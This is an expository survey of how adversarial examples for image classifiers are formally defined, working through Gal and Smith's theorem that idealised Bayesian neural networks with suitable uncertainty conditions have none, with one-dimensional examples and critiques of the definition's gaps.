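# Formal definitions of adversarial examples for idealised classifiers: training error, confidence near the training data, and coverage of the data manifold

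## What an adversarial example is, and what a formal definition must settle

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The designer usually starts with an ordinary input that the model handles correctly and changes it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, mostly with image classifiers, and the basic problem is still open. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even robustness to small, bounded changes as a largely unsolved problem, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

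One theoretical approach replaces the trained model with an idealised classifier, which is assumed to satisfy stated ideal conditions, such as making no errors on its training data. One can then try to prove that this classifier has adversarial examples, or that it has none. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a certain kind of idealised classifier has none. The value of such a theorem depends heavily on how it defines an adversarial example.

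### Classifiers, confidence and budgets

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. An image is represented as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each photograph is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Most of the theory needs only two classes, 0 and 1. The model then outputs a single number p(x), the probability that x belongs to class 1. A prediction is confident when p(x) is above 1−ε or below ε, for some small confidence threshold ε such as 0.1. Values in between mean "don't know". The training set is a finite list of inputs with their labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible.

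Deciding whether a change δ is small requires a norm, which measures its length. The Euclidean norm (written L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The perturbation budget ρ is the greatest length allowed, so an adversary starting at x can reach any x+δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the max norm, so each colour value may change by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

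### Two informal notions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in its present sense in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x, a network f and a chosen label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm ‖r‖₂ such that f(x+r) = l and every pixel of x+r stays between 0 and 1. They found hard-to-see changes that caused misclassification for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel left the images hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

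Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added confidence to the description, saying that a small worst-case change makes the model output a wrong answer with high confidence. They also gave a simple explanation of why a chosen change affects the output more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a linear model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and every weight has magnitude m. An adversary who shifts each input by ρ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ρmn. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about ρm√n. With n = 3,072 and ρ = 8/255, the adversary moves the sum by about 96m, while random shifts typically move it by about 1.7m.

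The first informal notion is a small change that flips a confident prediction, while the second involves no original image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images, keeping at each step whichever image scored highest for some class. For MNIST, they obtained images that no person would read as digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained the network with these images in a separate "fooling images" class and repeated the cycle 15 times, but the algorithm kept producing new fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the search was hardly needed. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A garbage example is an input of this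 kind, far from all valid data but still confidently classified.

### What the informal notions leave open

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. The definitions differ in about five choices.

Someone has to decide whose label is correct. Write f(x) for the model's label, c(x) for the true label and x′ for the changed input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) sets out three conventions:

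- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)

All three definitions agree if the model is right about x and the true label is the same at x and x′. They can disagree near a true class boundary. For example, a classifier that always correctly sorts temperatures into above and below freezing gives different labels to −0.01 and +0.01, even though the inputs are very close. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as an adversarial example, but the error-region definition does not, because the classifier makes no errors. Much applied work, including *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), uses the corrupted-instance definition, which assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

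Prediction change is also oddly symmetric, in that x is adversarial relative to x′ whenever x′ is adversarial relative to x. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises a similar puzzle about the usual definition but keeps that definition. But using a true label also raises a problem. Gal and Smith object that an oracle with a correct label for every possible input must have one for a completely blank image.

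A definition must also settle how large a change it allows. Goodfellow and colleagues based their budget on the precision of the data. A digital image typically discards anything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. That argument supports a budget of about 1/255, but the customary budget is eight times larger. The choice of norm also matters. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, almost exactly the same as turning one pixel from black to white. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies noise, blur and a change of saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, each with a max norm of 240/255, and it remains a picture of a rose hip. Another change with the same norm turns it into a picture of something else.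 A budget large enough to include the harmless changes therefore also includes some that make the original label wrong.

A norm may also be the wrong tool altogether. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues distinguish five things an attacker might be free to submit: a change no human can detect, a change that preserves the content, any input that looks unsuspicious, any input that carries the required content, or any input at all. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter only needs to preserve the content, because viewers will put up with heavy cropping. Rando and colleagues treat resistance to small, norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, which seems sensible.

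The number of errors depends heavily on whether an error must be confident to count. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network of radial basis function (RBF) units, each of which responds only near one point of the input space. On changed MNIST digits with ρ = 0.25 in the max norm, it was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. This is a bad failure if every wrong label counts, but close to a success if only confident mistakes do. The confidence threshold must be chosen carefully, because Salvatore and colleagues report that networks trained to be robust typically have a confidence of only 60–70% on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. With ε = 0.1, most of those correct answers would become "don't know".

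A definition must then settle whether answering "don't know" counts as a failure. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, compare three treatments. The traditional one counts every refusal as an error. A more recent one penalises refusals only on unchanged inputs. They propose a third, in which the penalty for refusing never rises, and usually falls, as the change gets larger. They show that the second treatment can hide frequent refusals on barely changed inputs. One existing method scored 75.5% under it on MNIST at ρ = 0.4, yet for 99.3% of test images the method refused some version changed by no more than 0.02. A model that refuses every input makes no confident errors but is useless. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, designed a contest with this in mind. Models sort pictures into birds and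 bicycles and may abstain on any adversarial input. An attacker wins with any picture that human judges unanimously give one label and the model confidently gives the other. To enter, a model must classify at least 80% of a set of clean images correctly. This rule requires coverage, the share of valid inputs that a model classifies confidently instead of answering "don't know".

The remaining choice is which inputs count as valid. Muthukumar and colleagues require an adversarial input to lie inside the domain of the task, reasoning that nobody asks the classifier for labels elsewhere. Their definition therefore excludes an image of static that a network confidently labels a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues count that confident label as a mistake, because they hold that the right response to such an image is a nearly uniform spread of probability over the classes.

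### Training points, the data manifold and the space around it

A simple classification problem can be drawn as two thin circles, one inside the other, on a large sheet of paper. Points on the inner circle belong to class 0 and points on the outer circle to class 1. The circles are the data manifold, the set on which valid inputs lie, and a few dozen dots on them are the training points. The sheet is the input space, and nearly all of it is blank.

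An adversary who starts at a dot can slide along the circle to another valid input, which has the same true label but may be far from any dot. The adversary can also step off the circle onto blank paper, where there may be no true label. Zero training error means that the model is right at the dots, but on its own it implies nothing about the rest of the circles or the blank paper. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a test problem of this shape from spheres in high-dimensional space.

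Codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold. A circle drawn on a flat sheet of paper has codimension 1, because the circle has one dimension and the sheet has two, so at each point there is one independent direction that leaves the circle. In three-dimensional space, the same circle has codimension 2. Turning an animal's head or dimming the light moves a photograph along the manifold, while changing pixels independently of each other moves it off. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the CIFAR-10 images of one class have about 20 dimensions out of 3,072, which makes the codimension around 3,050.

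They also measured the region that a standard network confidently assigns to one class, by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the class probability passed 0.9. This region had an effective dimension of about 3,060, which describes how evenly the samples spread over the available directions. A second estimate, which gives only a lower bound, was 500. Strictly, the region has all 3,072 dimensions, because the network's output is continuous and so any point above the threshold has a small ball around it that is also above. By either estimate, the network is confident over a far larger set than valid images occupy, and garbage examples are plentiful.

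### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of data

A model that answered "don't know" on the blank paper would avoid garbage examples, so it would help to have a model that registers how little data it has near a given input. The usual theoretical candidate is a Bayesian neural network (BNN). Ordinary training settles on a single value for the parameters ω. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution over ω and uses the training data D to update it to a posterior distribution p(ω|D), which gives high weight to the parameters that fit the data. The output is an average over all the member networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

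p(x) = ∫ p(x, ω) p(ω|D) dω

where p(x, ω) is the output of the single network with parameters ω. For deep networks nobody can compute this integral exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Gal and Smith describe as the "gold standard", approximates it by sampling. HMC treats a setting of the parameters as the position of a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the ball a random push, simulates the motion for a while and takes the end point as the next candidate sample, with an accept-or-reject step to correct for errors in the simulation. Averages over a long enough run approach the true posterior average. The method scales badly to large data sets, so in practice it serves mainly as a reference for small problems.

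Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For two classes,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which is 0 at p = 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. High entropy alone does not reveal why the model is undecided. If the task is to predict a fair coin, 0.5 is the best possible answer and more data will not improve it. An input unlike anything in the training set can also produce 0.5, because the member networks, which all fit the training data, extrapolate in different directions. The mutual information between the parameters and the label separates the two cases. It is the total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the member networks:

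I(x) = H(p(x)) − average over ω of H(p(x, ω))

| Input | Member outputs | Average p(x) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | all 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Fair coin | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unseen | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Mutual information is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to lack of data. It lies between 0 and the total entropy, so when it is high, the averaged output cannot be close to 0 or 1. It directly measures disagreement among the members, so it would be near zero on a garbage image if they all gave the same confident answer. Whether the members disagree far from the data depends on the prior and the architecture.

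### Why study a classifier that nobody has

Real networks fail for several reasons at once, and an experiment that finds an adversarial example seldom shows which reason caused it. Some failures come from imperfect learning. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does not guarantee finding it. Other failures are inherent in the classification problem, so more data or computation cannot prevent them. Suppose a point of class 0 and a point of class 1 are less than 2ρ apart. Their midpoint is within ρ of both, so a classifier that had to give each point's label to everything within ρ of it would need to give the midpoint both labels.

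An idealised classifier removes the first kind of failure by assumption, so any adversarial examples that remain must come from the problem or from the definition. Zero training error is not a strong enough assumption for this. Szegedy and colleagues had a small MNIST network with no training errors, and an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel still made it misclassify its entire training set. Gal and Smith therefore added a condition about uncertainty away from the training data, and they used a definition that covers both confident flips and garbage examples.

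## Gal and Smith's idealised classifier: the conditions and the proof

Gal and Smith stated their theorem for an idealised BNN whose member networks all fit the training data perfectly. They assumed that the BNN is confident and right close to whatever it has learned, and that the member networks disagree everywhere else, so the BNN is confident only where it is right. The title of the paper's first version claimed that such networks "cannot have adversarial examples". The later title refers to "sufficient conditions", which is fairer because the proof is short and nearly all the substance is in the conditions.

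### The two-part definition

Gal and Smith count an input as adversarial in either of two cases:

1. It lies far from the training data, but the model still classifies it with high output probability.
2. It has the form x+η, where η is a small perturbation, the model classifies both x and x+η with high output probability, and the two predicted classes differ.

High output probability means that p(x) passes the confidence threshold, for which Gal and Smith suggest ε = 0.1. At that threshold, a wrong answer with p = 0.85 is not adversarial, and a model can always avoid adversarial examples, as defined here, by answering "don't know". Case 1 covers garbage examples. Case 2 is the prediction-change convention with the added requirement that the model be confident both before and after the perturbation, which may be perceptible or imperceptible. Neither case depends on a true label, which fits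 their objection to oracles. The definition doesn't quantify "far" or "small", but in the proof an input is far from the data when it lies outside a set of balls drawn around the training points.

### The conditions

The theorem is for two classes and requires p(x) to vary continuously with x. The finite training set X is sampled from a data distribution under which input x has label y with probability q(y|x).

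Gal and Smith first assume that no training point carries both labels. If X contained both (x, 0) and (x, 1), a model without errors would have to output both 0 and 1 at x. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 can cause this problem. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves a related result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training points. When the number of neighbours is fixed, their robustness falls to zero with growing data wherever q(1|x) is strictly between 0 and 1, because more data there puts points with opposite labels ever closer together.

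The next ingredient is a set 𝒯 of transformations that leave the label distribution unchanged:

q(y|T(x)) = q(y|x) for every x and every T in 𝒯

For images, 𝒯 might include shifts and slight local deformations. Applying every transformation to every training point gives an enlarged training set

X_𝒯 = {T(x) : x in X, T in 𝒯}

in which T(x) inherits the label of x. This set may be infinite. Nobody trains a model on it, and it appears only in the proof. In practice a designer builds the invariance into the architecture, so that the output at T(x) always equals the output at x. A network that fits x then automatically fits all the transformed copies of x.

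The enlarged set must also be free of ambiguity, and the assumption about X does not quite ensure this. Suppose two training points both have q(1|x) = 0.6, but one received label 1 and the other label 0. A transformation may carry one onto the other, which would then have both labels. An appendix to the paper makes the stronger assumption that every valid input has only one possible label, which removes the problem.

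The zero-error condition requires every member network to output exactly 1 at each class-1 point of X_𝒯 and exactly 0 at each class-0 point, so the average p(x) has the same values at these points. The usual output layer never reaches 0 or 1 with finite weights, but the proof also works if p is above 1−ε at the class-1 points and below ε at the class-0 points.

Continuity extends the good behaviour from points to balls. If p(x) = 1 and p is continuous, then p stays above 1−ε at every input close enough to x. Each point x in X_𝒯 therefore has a radius δ_x > 0 such that the model confidently predicts x's label throughout the ball

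B(x, δ_x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ < δ_x}

This is the paper's lemma. The union of all these balls, D′, is the region where the model is entitled to be confident.

The last condition concerns everything outside D′. There the mutual information between the parameters and the label, I(x), must exceed the entropy of the threshold:

I(x) > H(ε) for every x outside D′

For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.469 bits. Gal and Smith describe this condition as requiring uncertainty to grow fast enough away from the data. It is by far the strongest condition because it applies to every point of the input space outside the balls.

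### The proof

Every input x in D′ lies in a ball around some point c of the enlarged training set. If c has label 1, then p(x) > 1−ε, and if c has label 0, then p(x) < ε. Either way, the model confidently gives x the same label as c. Balls around points of opposite classes cannot overlap, because p would have to be both above 1−ε and below ε at any input they shared.

Now take an input x outside D′. Mutual information never exceeds the total entropy, so

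H(p(x)) ≥ I(x) > H(ε)

The entropy H(p) rises steadily from p = 0 to p = 0.5 and then falls symmetrically to p = 1. It therefore exceeds H(ε) only if ε < p(x) < 1−ε, which means the model's output is "don't know".

Every confidently classified input thus lies in D′ and has the same predicted class as the centre of its ball. This rules out garbage examples, because an input outside D′ never gets a confident prediction. For the other kind of adversarial example, an adversary perturbs a confidently classified input in the ball around c. The predicted class stays the same while the input remains in that ball, and the prediction is no longer confident if the input leaves all the balls. The adversary can therefore get a confident prediction of the other class only by moving the input into a ball around a training point of that class. Gal and Smith treat that prediction as correct because it agrees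 with the centre of the new ball, so a "small" perturbation has to mean one too short to reach such a ball.

If p changes by at most L per unit of distance, then each δ_x can be at least ε/L, and crossing from p > 1−ε to p < ε takes a distance of more than (1−2ε)/L. The conditions place no limit on L. They guarantee a positive radius around each training point, but not that the radius is at least as large as a given perturbation budget ρ. If the enlarged set is infinite, the radii could shrink towards zero.

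The inequality I(x) > H(ε) also needs repair, because no continuous model with training points of both classes can satisfy it everywhere outside D′. Read literally, the theorem therefore applies to no model. D′ is a union of open balls, so the points on its edge lie outside it, and the uncertainty condition applies to them. Just inside the edge, p is above 1−ε or below ε, so by continuity it is at least 1−ε or at most ε on the edge. The entropy there, and hence the mutual information I(x), is at most H(ε).

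A second threshold fixes this. The balls can be drawn where p is within 0.3 of the right answer instead of 0.1, while the condition outside them remains I(x) > H(0.1). The entropy on the edge can then be as high as H(0.3) = 0.88 bits, which leaves room for I(x) to exceed H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. Inside a ball, p is still on the same side of one half as the centre's label, so any confident prediction there agrees with the centre. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

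### A one-dimensional example

Let the input be a single number, with one class-1 training point at 0, one class-0 training point at 1, and ε = 0.1. Each member network approximates a step function that outputs 1 at the first training point and 0 at the second, and switches at a position distributed uniformly over (0, 1). At an input x between the training points, a share 1−x of the members have not yet switched and still output 1, so p(x) = 1−x.

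The members must also disagree beyond the training points. Suppose that, to the left of 0, half the members switch their output from 1 to 0 at positions spread uniformly over (−0.5, 0), and the other half keep the output 1. At x = −0.3, three fifths of the switching half have switched, which is 30% of all members, so p = 0.7. More generally, p(x) = 1−|x| from 0 down to x = −0.5, and p stays at 0.5 to the left of that. The same pattern holds in mirror image to the right of 1.

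Each member outputs 0 or 1 almost everywhere and so has practically no entropy of its own. The mutual information therefore equals the total entropy of the average:

| Input x | p(x) | I(x) in bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | 1 | don't know |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | don't know |
| −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | class 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | class 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | don't know |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | don't know |
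| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | class 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | don't know |

The model is confident of class 1 on (−0.1, 0.1) and of class 0 on (0.9, 1.1). An adversary has to move the input by more than 0.8 to flip a confident prediction. At the four endpoints the mutual information equals H(0.1), which is the edge problem described above. With the repaired condition, the balls are (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 1.3), and the mutual information outside them is at least 0.88 bits. That margin also allows the members to be steep continuous curves rather than exact steps.

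The members' behaviour beyond the training points matters. Suppose every member had only the one switch between 0 and 1. The training error would still be zero and p would still be continuous, but p would equal 1 at every negative input. The model would assign the garbage example −1,000 to class 1 with complete certainty. Averaging the members would not help, because they all agree there.

### Coverage and the look-up table

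The classifier in this example is little more than a look-up table, since its output depends only on the label of the nearest training point and the distance d to it. Near a class-1 point p = 1−d, near a class-0 point p = d, and p levels off at 0.5 when d reaches 0.5. The same rule works in any number of dimensions, as long as training points of opposite classes are at least 1 apart. Applied to CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 0.1, the classifier would be confident only within 0.1 of a stored photograph. Raising all 3,072 colour values by one step out of 255 moves a photograph by 0.22, so the classifier would output "don't know" for a very slightly brightened copy of a stored photograph.

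Such a table has no adversarial examples under the two-part definition, but it is useless. Gal and Smith recognise that many models are trivially robust in this way, and say the main challenge is to prove something about models with high coverage. They use the enlarged training set X_𝒯 to address this. A table that stores only X gives p = 0.5 on most transformed copies of its training points, so it fails the zero-error condition on X_𝒯.

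Extending the one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the valid inputs are spread evenly over [−0.3, 0.3] for class 1 and over [0.7, 1.3] for class 0. Each interval has length 0.6, and the original model is confident on a length of 0.2 in each, so its coverage is one third. Now let 𝒯 contain every shift along an interval, with points that leave one end wrapping around to the other. These shifts never change a label, and together they move each training point to every position in its interval, so the enlarged training set consists of both intervals in full.

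Members that fit the enlarged set can switch only between 0.3 and 0.7, or beyond the outer ends. If the inner switch is uniform on (0.3, 0.7), and half the members also switch within 0.5 of each outer end as before, the model is confident on (−0.4, 0.34) and (0.66, 1.4). Coverage rises from one third to 100%. The distance an adversary must cross falls from 0.8 to 0.32, because valid inputs of the two classes are closer together than the original training points were. Gal and Smith use rotations in the same way for two concentric spheres, where a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point on each.

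Full coverage requires every valid input to be a transformed copy of some training point. Whether this holds depends on what 𝒯 contains, and the paper describes 𝒯 in two ways. The formal definition includes all transformations under which the data distribution is invariant. If each valid input has only one possible label, then swapping any two valid inputs of the same class and leaving everything else in place is such a transformation. The training set enlarged by these transformations then contains every valid input, so zero error on it means that the model already classifies all valid inputs correctly. In the informal discussion, Gal and Smith instead take the transformations from the model's own architecture. This is closer to something an engineer can build, but an architecture that handles shifts may not handle a new breed of dog, so full coverage is not guaranteed.

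### From zero expected error to invariance

In an appendix, Gal and Smith try to connect these invariances to something measurable. They argue that a model with zero expected error, meaning zero error over the whole data distribution and not just the training set, must have all the invariances of the data. Let f(x) be the predicted label, and assume that each input has only one possible label. The argument has three steps:

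1. Since the expected error is zero, f(x) is the one possible label of x, for almost all x.
2. If T leaves the label distribution unchanged, T(x) has the same one possible label as x.
3. The model is also right about T(x), so f(T(x)) = f(x) for almost all x.

Gal and Smith also assume that test error is representative of expected error, and they treat accuracy above 99% on the MNIST test digits as evidence of high coverage.

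The last step of the argument has a technical gap. A model with zero expected error can still make mistakes on a set of inputs with total probability zero, and a transformation T might send many inputs into that set. For example, T could replace every picture of a cat with the same picture of a cat. A model could be wrong about that picture and still have zero expected error. Requiring T to spread its results over the data, as rotations and shifts do, closes the gap.

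A more serious problem is that low error implies high coverage only if unconfident answers count as errors. A model that outputs p = 0.6 on every class-1 input and p = 0.4 on every class-0 input makes no errors, but with ε = 0.1 it is never confident, so its coverage is zero. The argument also assumes an error of exactly zero, and a test accuracy of 99% does not determine which inputs make up the remaining 1%.

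### Which other models qualify

The proof uses the mutual information only as a lower bound on the entropy of p(x). The proof would also work for any model that has p(x) between ε and 1−ε everywhere outside D′, even a single network with no mutual information. This is why Gal and Smith can extend the result to models that are not Bayesian.

Their main Bayesian example is a network with one hidden layer of sine units, which approaches a Gaussian process as the number of units grows. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly a function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel used here, the correlation falls towards zero as the distance between the inputs grows. The training labels therefore carry almost no information about a distant input, and p returns to 0.5. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty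 Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the classic case of "input distance awareness", in which some measure of uncertainty reflects the distance between an input and the training data. An ordinary deep classifier's confidence depends instead on the distance from the decision boundary, so it can be very high far from any data.

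Even the RBF kernel does not guarantee the mutual-information condition. Each function drawn from the process gives a score, which the logistic function 1/(1+e^(−score)) converts to a probability. If the scores far from the data have a standard deviation of 1, most of these probabilities are near 0.5 and the mutual information is less than 0.15 bits. That is well below the required 0.469, even though p is 0.5 and the prediction is correctly uncertain. With a standard deviation of 4, the mutual information is above 0.5 bits and the condition holds. The condition is therefore stricter than the theorem needs.

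An RBF network reaches a similar result with a single set of parameters. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, write its output as a weighted sum of local responses:

φ(x) = Σ a_c exp(−β_c ‖x − c‖²)

Here I have fixed the exponent at 2, while their formula allows others.

Each c is a centroid, a point near which one unit responds. The parameter β_c controls how narrow the response is, and a_c is its weight. Far from every centroid, all the responses are near zero, so φ(x) is too. In the two-class case, the logistic function maps a score of zero to p = 0.5.

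Gal and Smith add the qualification that the output must collapse to 0.5 quickly enough. The one-dimensional example, with one unit at 0 with weight a and one at 1 with weight −a, shows why. With β = 10 and a = 6, the model has p = 0.998 at the training point 0 and is confident of class 1 only within about 0.3 of it. With β = 0.1, the two responses overlap heavily, and a must be 63 to give the same p at 0. The model then has p = 0.97 at x = −5, which is five times as far from the nearest training point as the two training points are from each other. Both networks fit the data equally well, but only the one with β = 10 behaves as the theorem requires.

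Stacking several RBF layers can destroy the property. Khanna and colleagues found that training placed centroids near all the classes but one and let the remaining class map to zero. Inputs far from all data also map to zero, so the network confidently assigned them to the left-out class. They added a mechanism that keeps such inputs at zero through all later layers, but it failed because some units became so wide during training that they responded to almost everything. They then had to penalise wide units as well. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) describes a model that computes features with an ordinary deep network and rejects an input whose features are far from every class centroid. Training pulls the features of the training data towards the centroids, but it does not determine where the features of other inputs end up.

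Nearest neighbour with a rejection threshold is the simplest model on the list. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) gives a version with two parameters, σ and τ. The algorithm first deletes every training point that has a point of another class within distance σ. For a new input, it returns the label of the nearest remaining point if that point is closer than τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". If σ is at least 2τ, balls of radius τ around remaining points of different classes cannot overlap, so any label the algorithm returns matches the label at the centre of any ball containing the input. The argument does not need continuity because the designer chooses the radius.

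Balcan and colleagues note that a smaller τ reduces errors but also lowers coverage, because the classifier answers "don't know" more often. Gal and Smith say that plain nearest neighbour has low coverage unless the training set is infinite. They suggest measuring distance between features that already have the right invariances, so that a finite set is enough. They also point out that a single distance threshold suits some regions better than others, since it should be small where data are dense and larger where data are sparse. A threshold on p avoids choosing a distance for each region.

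Standard deep classifiers do not meet the conditions, because their outputs far from the data can be arbitrarily confident. Gal and Smith argue that no change to the training loss can prevent this, since nobody can train a network on every point outside the training set. Adding a third class for "don't know" has the same problem, because that class would need infinitely many examples.

### Whether such a network exists

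Gal and Smith say that their proof is not an existence proof. The one-dimensional example shows that the repaired conditions are consistent, but it uses a hand-picked distribution over step functions, and they accept that some real BNN architectures will not meet the conditions. They left it to experiment to determine whether real networks come close, and later evidence suggests that they do not. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that even BNNs sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are highly susceptible to attack.

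Checking the uncertainty condition directly is also hard, because it covers a continuum of inputs in thousands of dimensions. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) considers a related condition, that uncertainty should rise with distance from the nearest training point, and describes checking it at every input as intractable. It instead proposes sampling directions and measuring the fraction along which uncertainty rises away from the nearest training point. A high score is useful evidence about typical inputs, but the samples can miss a small region where the classifier is confident, and an adversary searches for such regions.

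## Whether Gal and Smith's definition captures the informal idea

A network that met all of Gal and Smith's conditions might still have what people ordinarily call adversarial examples, because their definitions have several gaps.

### How small is small, and how far is far

Gal and Smith do not specify how small the perturbation η must be. If η can be any size, every useful classifier has adversarial examples. For example, η could be the difference between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and a good classifier assigns the two photographs different labels with high confidence. The theorem rules out only perturbations shorter than the gap between balls of opposite label, and the size of that gap depends on the model.

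For images the gap cannot be zero. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set is uniformly continuous. A flip requires p to change by at least 1−2ε, so there is some distance d such that no step shorter than d can cause one. But d could be far too small to matter. A limit L on how fast p changes gives a usable distance, (1−2ε)/L. With ε = 0.1, a model has no flips within the customary CIFAR-10 budget, a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, if L is at most 0.8/1.74 = 0.46. Gal and Smith guessed that L is related to the model's uncertainty estimates, but they did not derive a relation.

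"Far" has a similar problem. In the proof it means outside the balls, and the model's output determines their size. If every position in the one-dimensional example with training points at 0 and 1 is multiplied by 1,000, the repaired conditions still hold, and the model is now confident at x = 90, which is 90 units from the nearest training point. This is sensible generalisation if valid inputs are spread over hundreds of units, but x = 90 is a garbage example if they all lie within one unit of a training point, and the proof does not distinguish between the two cases.

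A model can also be wrong because its prediction stays the same when the true label changes. Suppose the ball around a photograph of a cat includes images that people would call dogs, and the model confidently labels them "cat". Its prediction for these images matches its prediction at the centre of the ball, so the definition doesn't count them as adversarial. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls such inputs "invariance-based" adversarial examples. A definition must use true labels to include them.

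### What the enlarged training set may contain

Under a literal reading of the definition of 𝒯, zero error on the enlarged training set means zero error on all valid inputs. The theorem then becomes the near-truism that a model has no adversarial examples if it is confidently right on every valid input and unsure away from them.

An engineer can build in invariance to a more structured set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, but these cover only part of the variation in photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimated roughly 20 dimensions for one CIFAR-10 class. Shifts account for two of these at most, and rotation, scale, brightness and contrast for one each. That leaves about 14 for changes such as a new pose or a different breed, which nobody knows how to write down as transformations. A network with all six invariances built in would still have to cover the remaining directions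 by ordinary generalisation.

Gal and Smith also write that zero error on the enlarged set implies an invariant architecture, but it implies equal outputs only on that set. A network could classify every rotated copy of its training points correctly and still change its output when other inputs are rotated.

### How sharply the members must disagree

The repaired uncertainty condition works with any two thresholds ε < ε′ < 1/2, where ε sets both the confidence requirement and the condition outside the balls, and ε′ sets the balls. The choice of thresholds determines how decided the individual members have to be.

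If ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.1, their entropies are 0.29 and 0.47 bits. On the edge of a class-1 ball, p is 0.9, so the total entropy is 0.47 bits. For the mutual information to exceed 0.29 bits, the members' average entropy must be below 0.18 bits, which is roughly the entropy of a member with 97% confidence. So nearly every member must be highly confident, with about 8% of them confident in the opposite class. With the wider pair of 0.1 and 0.3, members need only about 92% confidence.

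### When "don't know" is the attack

An adversary who cannot change a classifier's prediction to another class may still be able to make the classifier uncertain. Under Gal and Smith's definition, the altered input is not an adversarial example, however small the change.

Erasing a confident answer can take a much smaller change than flipping it. A model with L = 0.46 has no flips within the customary CIFAR-10 budget, which allows a change of up to eight steps out of 255 in each colour value. But the same limit guarantees a confident answer only within 0.1/0.46 = 0.22 of a training point, which is the length of a one-step change in every colour value. A slightly larger change could make the model output "don't know".

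In the one-dimensional example with full coverage, this can affect 43% of all valid inputs. Valid inputs of class 1 fill [−0.3, 0.3] and those of class 0 fill [0.7, 1.3], while the model is confident on (−0.4, 0.34) and (0.66, 1.4). An adversary with a budget of 0.2 cannot flip a confident answer, because the gap between the two confident regions is 0.32. But it can push any class-1 input above 0.14 or below −0.2 into "don't know", and the same holds for class 0 by symmetry.

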